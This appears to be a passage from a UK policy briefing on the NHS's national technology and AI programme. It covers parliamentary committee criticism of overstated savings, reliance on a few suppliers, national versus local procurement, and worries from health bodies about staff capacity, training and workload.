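A second Commons committee has criticised how the government promotes technology. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government and cites as an example a supposed saving of £45 billion a year across the public sector. The MPs thought such figures damaged the government's credibility and taught civil servants that optimism is rewarded more than results. NHS England's estimate for the NHS programmes, £41 billion in July and £43 billion in August, is more cautious because it covers ten years and allows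 for uncertainty. But it could have the same effect if ministers keep describing it as a saving.

The committee also found that poor data on digital spending prevented the government from making informed decisions. It worried about dependence on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft and Palantir, which have large roles in the NHS programme through Copilot and the Federated Data Platform. Changing supplier becomes harder once hundreds of thousands of staff rely on one product, so the NHS may be best placed to negotiate before the rollout finishes.

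### National decisions or local choice

Reviewers disagree about who should choose the technology. Sir Ciarán Devane of the NHS Alliance wants "maximising the discretion of local leaders" to be the general principle, so that they can buy what suits their populations. Healthcare Management reports that he also asked which tools will be mandatory and how the £10 billion will become practical support. Gill and Thompson partly answered the first question in July, when they told peers that three Federated Data Platform tools would be compulsory.

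The Lords Science and Technology Committee concluded in November that the NHS has plenty of innovations but struggles to adopt the ones that work (*Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure, save lives*, 2026). It blamed unclear accountability and poor funding arrangements. The committee wants the NHS to commission the best products nationally and deliver them regionally, as it does with genetic testing. It also recommended a named senior person responsible for innovation in each trust and a protected budget for putting new tools into use. The government normally has two months to reply.

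The National Programme for IT failed partly because it imposed systems on hospitals. Between 2011 and 2014 the government instead gave trusts little direction, a policy known as "letting a thousand flowers bloom". The National Audit Office found that these shifts between central control and a hands-off approach had helped to leave the NHS with many ageing systems that do not connect.

The best compromise is probably for national NHS bodies to enforce common standards and pay for implementation while trusts choose most of their own products. The national bodies were already trying something like this in 2020, but the standards were unfinished and trusts received little help. A protected implementation budget would address the lack of help and make it harder for trusts to spend the money on other pressures.

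The King's Fund was more positive about the July announcement than the committees have been about NHS technology generally. Pritesh Mistry thought the government had set out a "clearer vision" and particularly welcomed its promise to measure benefits as they appear. But he saw limited evidence on how much AI triage and notetaking could raise productivity across the NHS, a concern similar to the BMJ's objection about clinical evidence.

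Mistry gave the basics as much weight as the new tools. The King's Fund warned that trusts differ so widely in digital maturity that patients in some areas could gain much less than others, and that staff need time, training and support from their leaders. Mistry wanted the funding to "create the capacity to change", which he said had not happened in the past. The government appears to agree, since its March plan aimed to spend half of the investment on change and better outcomes. Keeping to that aim will depend on trusts releasing clinicians from appointments to learn, while ministers are pressing trusts to cut waiting lists.

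A recent contract change required GPs to accept online requests throughout the working day. When the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, surveyed GPs a month later, three-quarters reported a higher workload and 55% reported worse patient care, according to Otto. The survey came so soon after the change that it may have caught the worst of the disruption, and unhappy GPs may have been more likely to answer. Still, the results suggest that AI triage, which will make it easier to send a request at any hour, could cause similar problems if it arrives before practices are ready.

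The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy raised a similar concern. It was encouraged by the investment but feared that some members and their employers lacked the "confidence, skills or system infrastructure" to adopt the tools. Euan McComiskie, who leads its work on health data and technology, asked for training and guidance as well as suitable software and hardware. The society has produced an online digital skills course for physiotherapists and related professions. The extra support that Thompson described is for trusts, so it may not reach physiotherapists who work elsewhere.

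The most pessimistic assessment is of the NHS as a whole. The Institute for Government think tank's *Performance Tracker 2026* finds that NHS performance has stabilised under Labour, but that the service is unlikely to achieve any of the government's goals because the demands on it compete. A trust must cut waiting times, balance its budget and move care out of hospital in the same three years, often with the same managers. Installing AI tools adds to the managers' work at first, even if the tools save time later.
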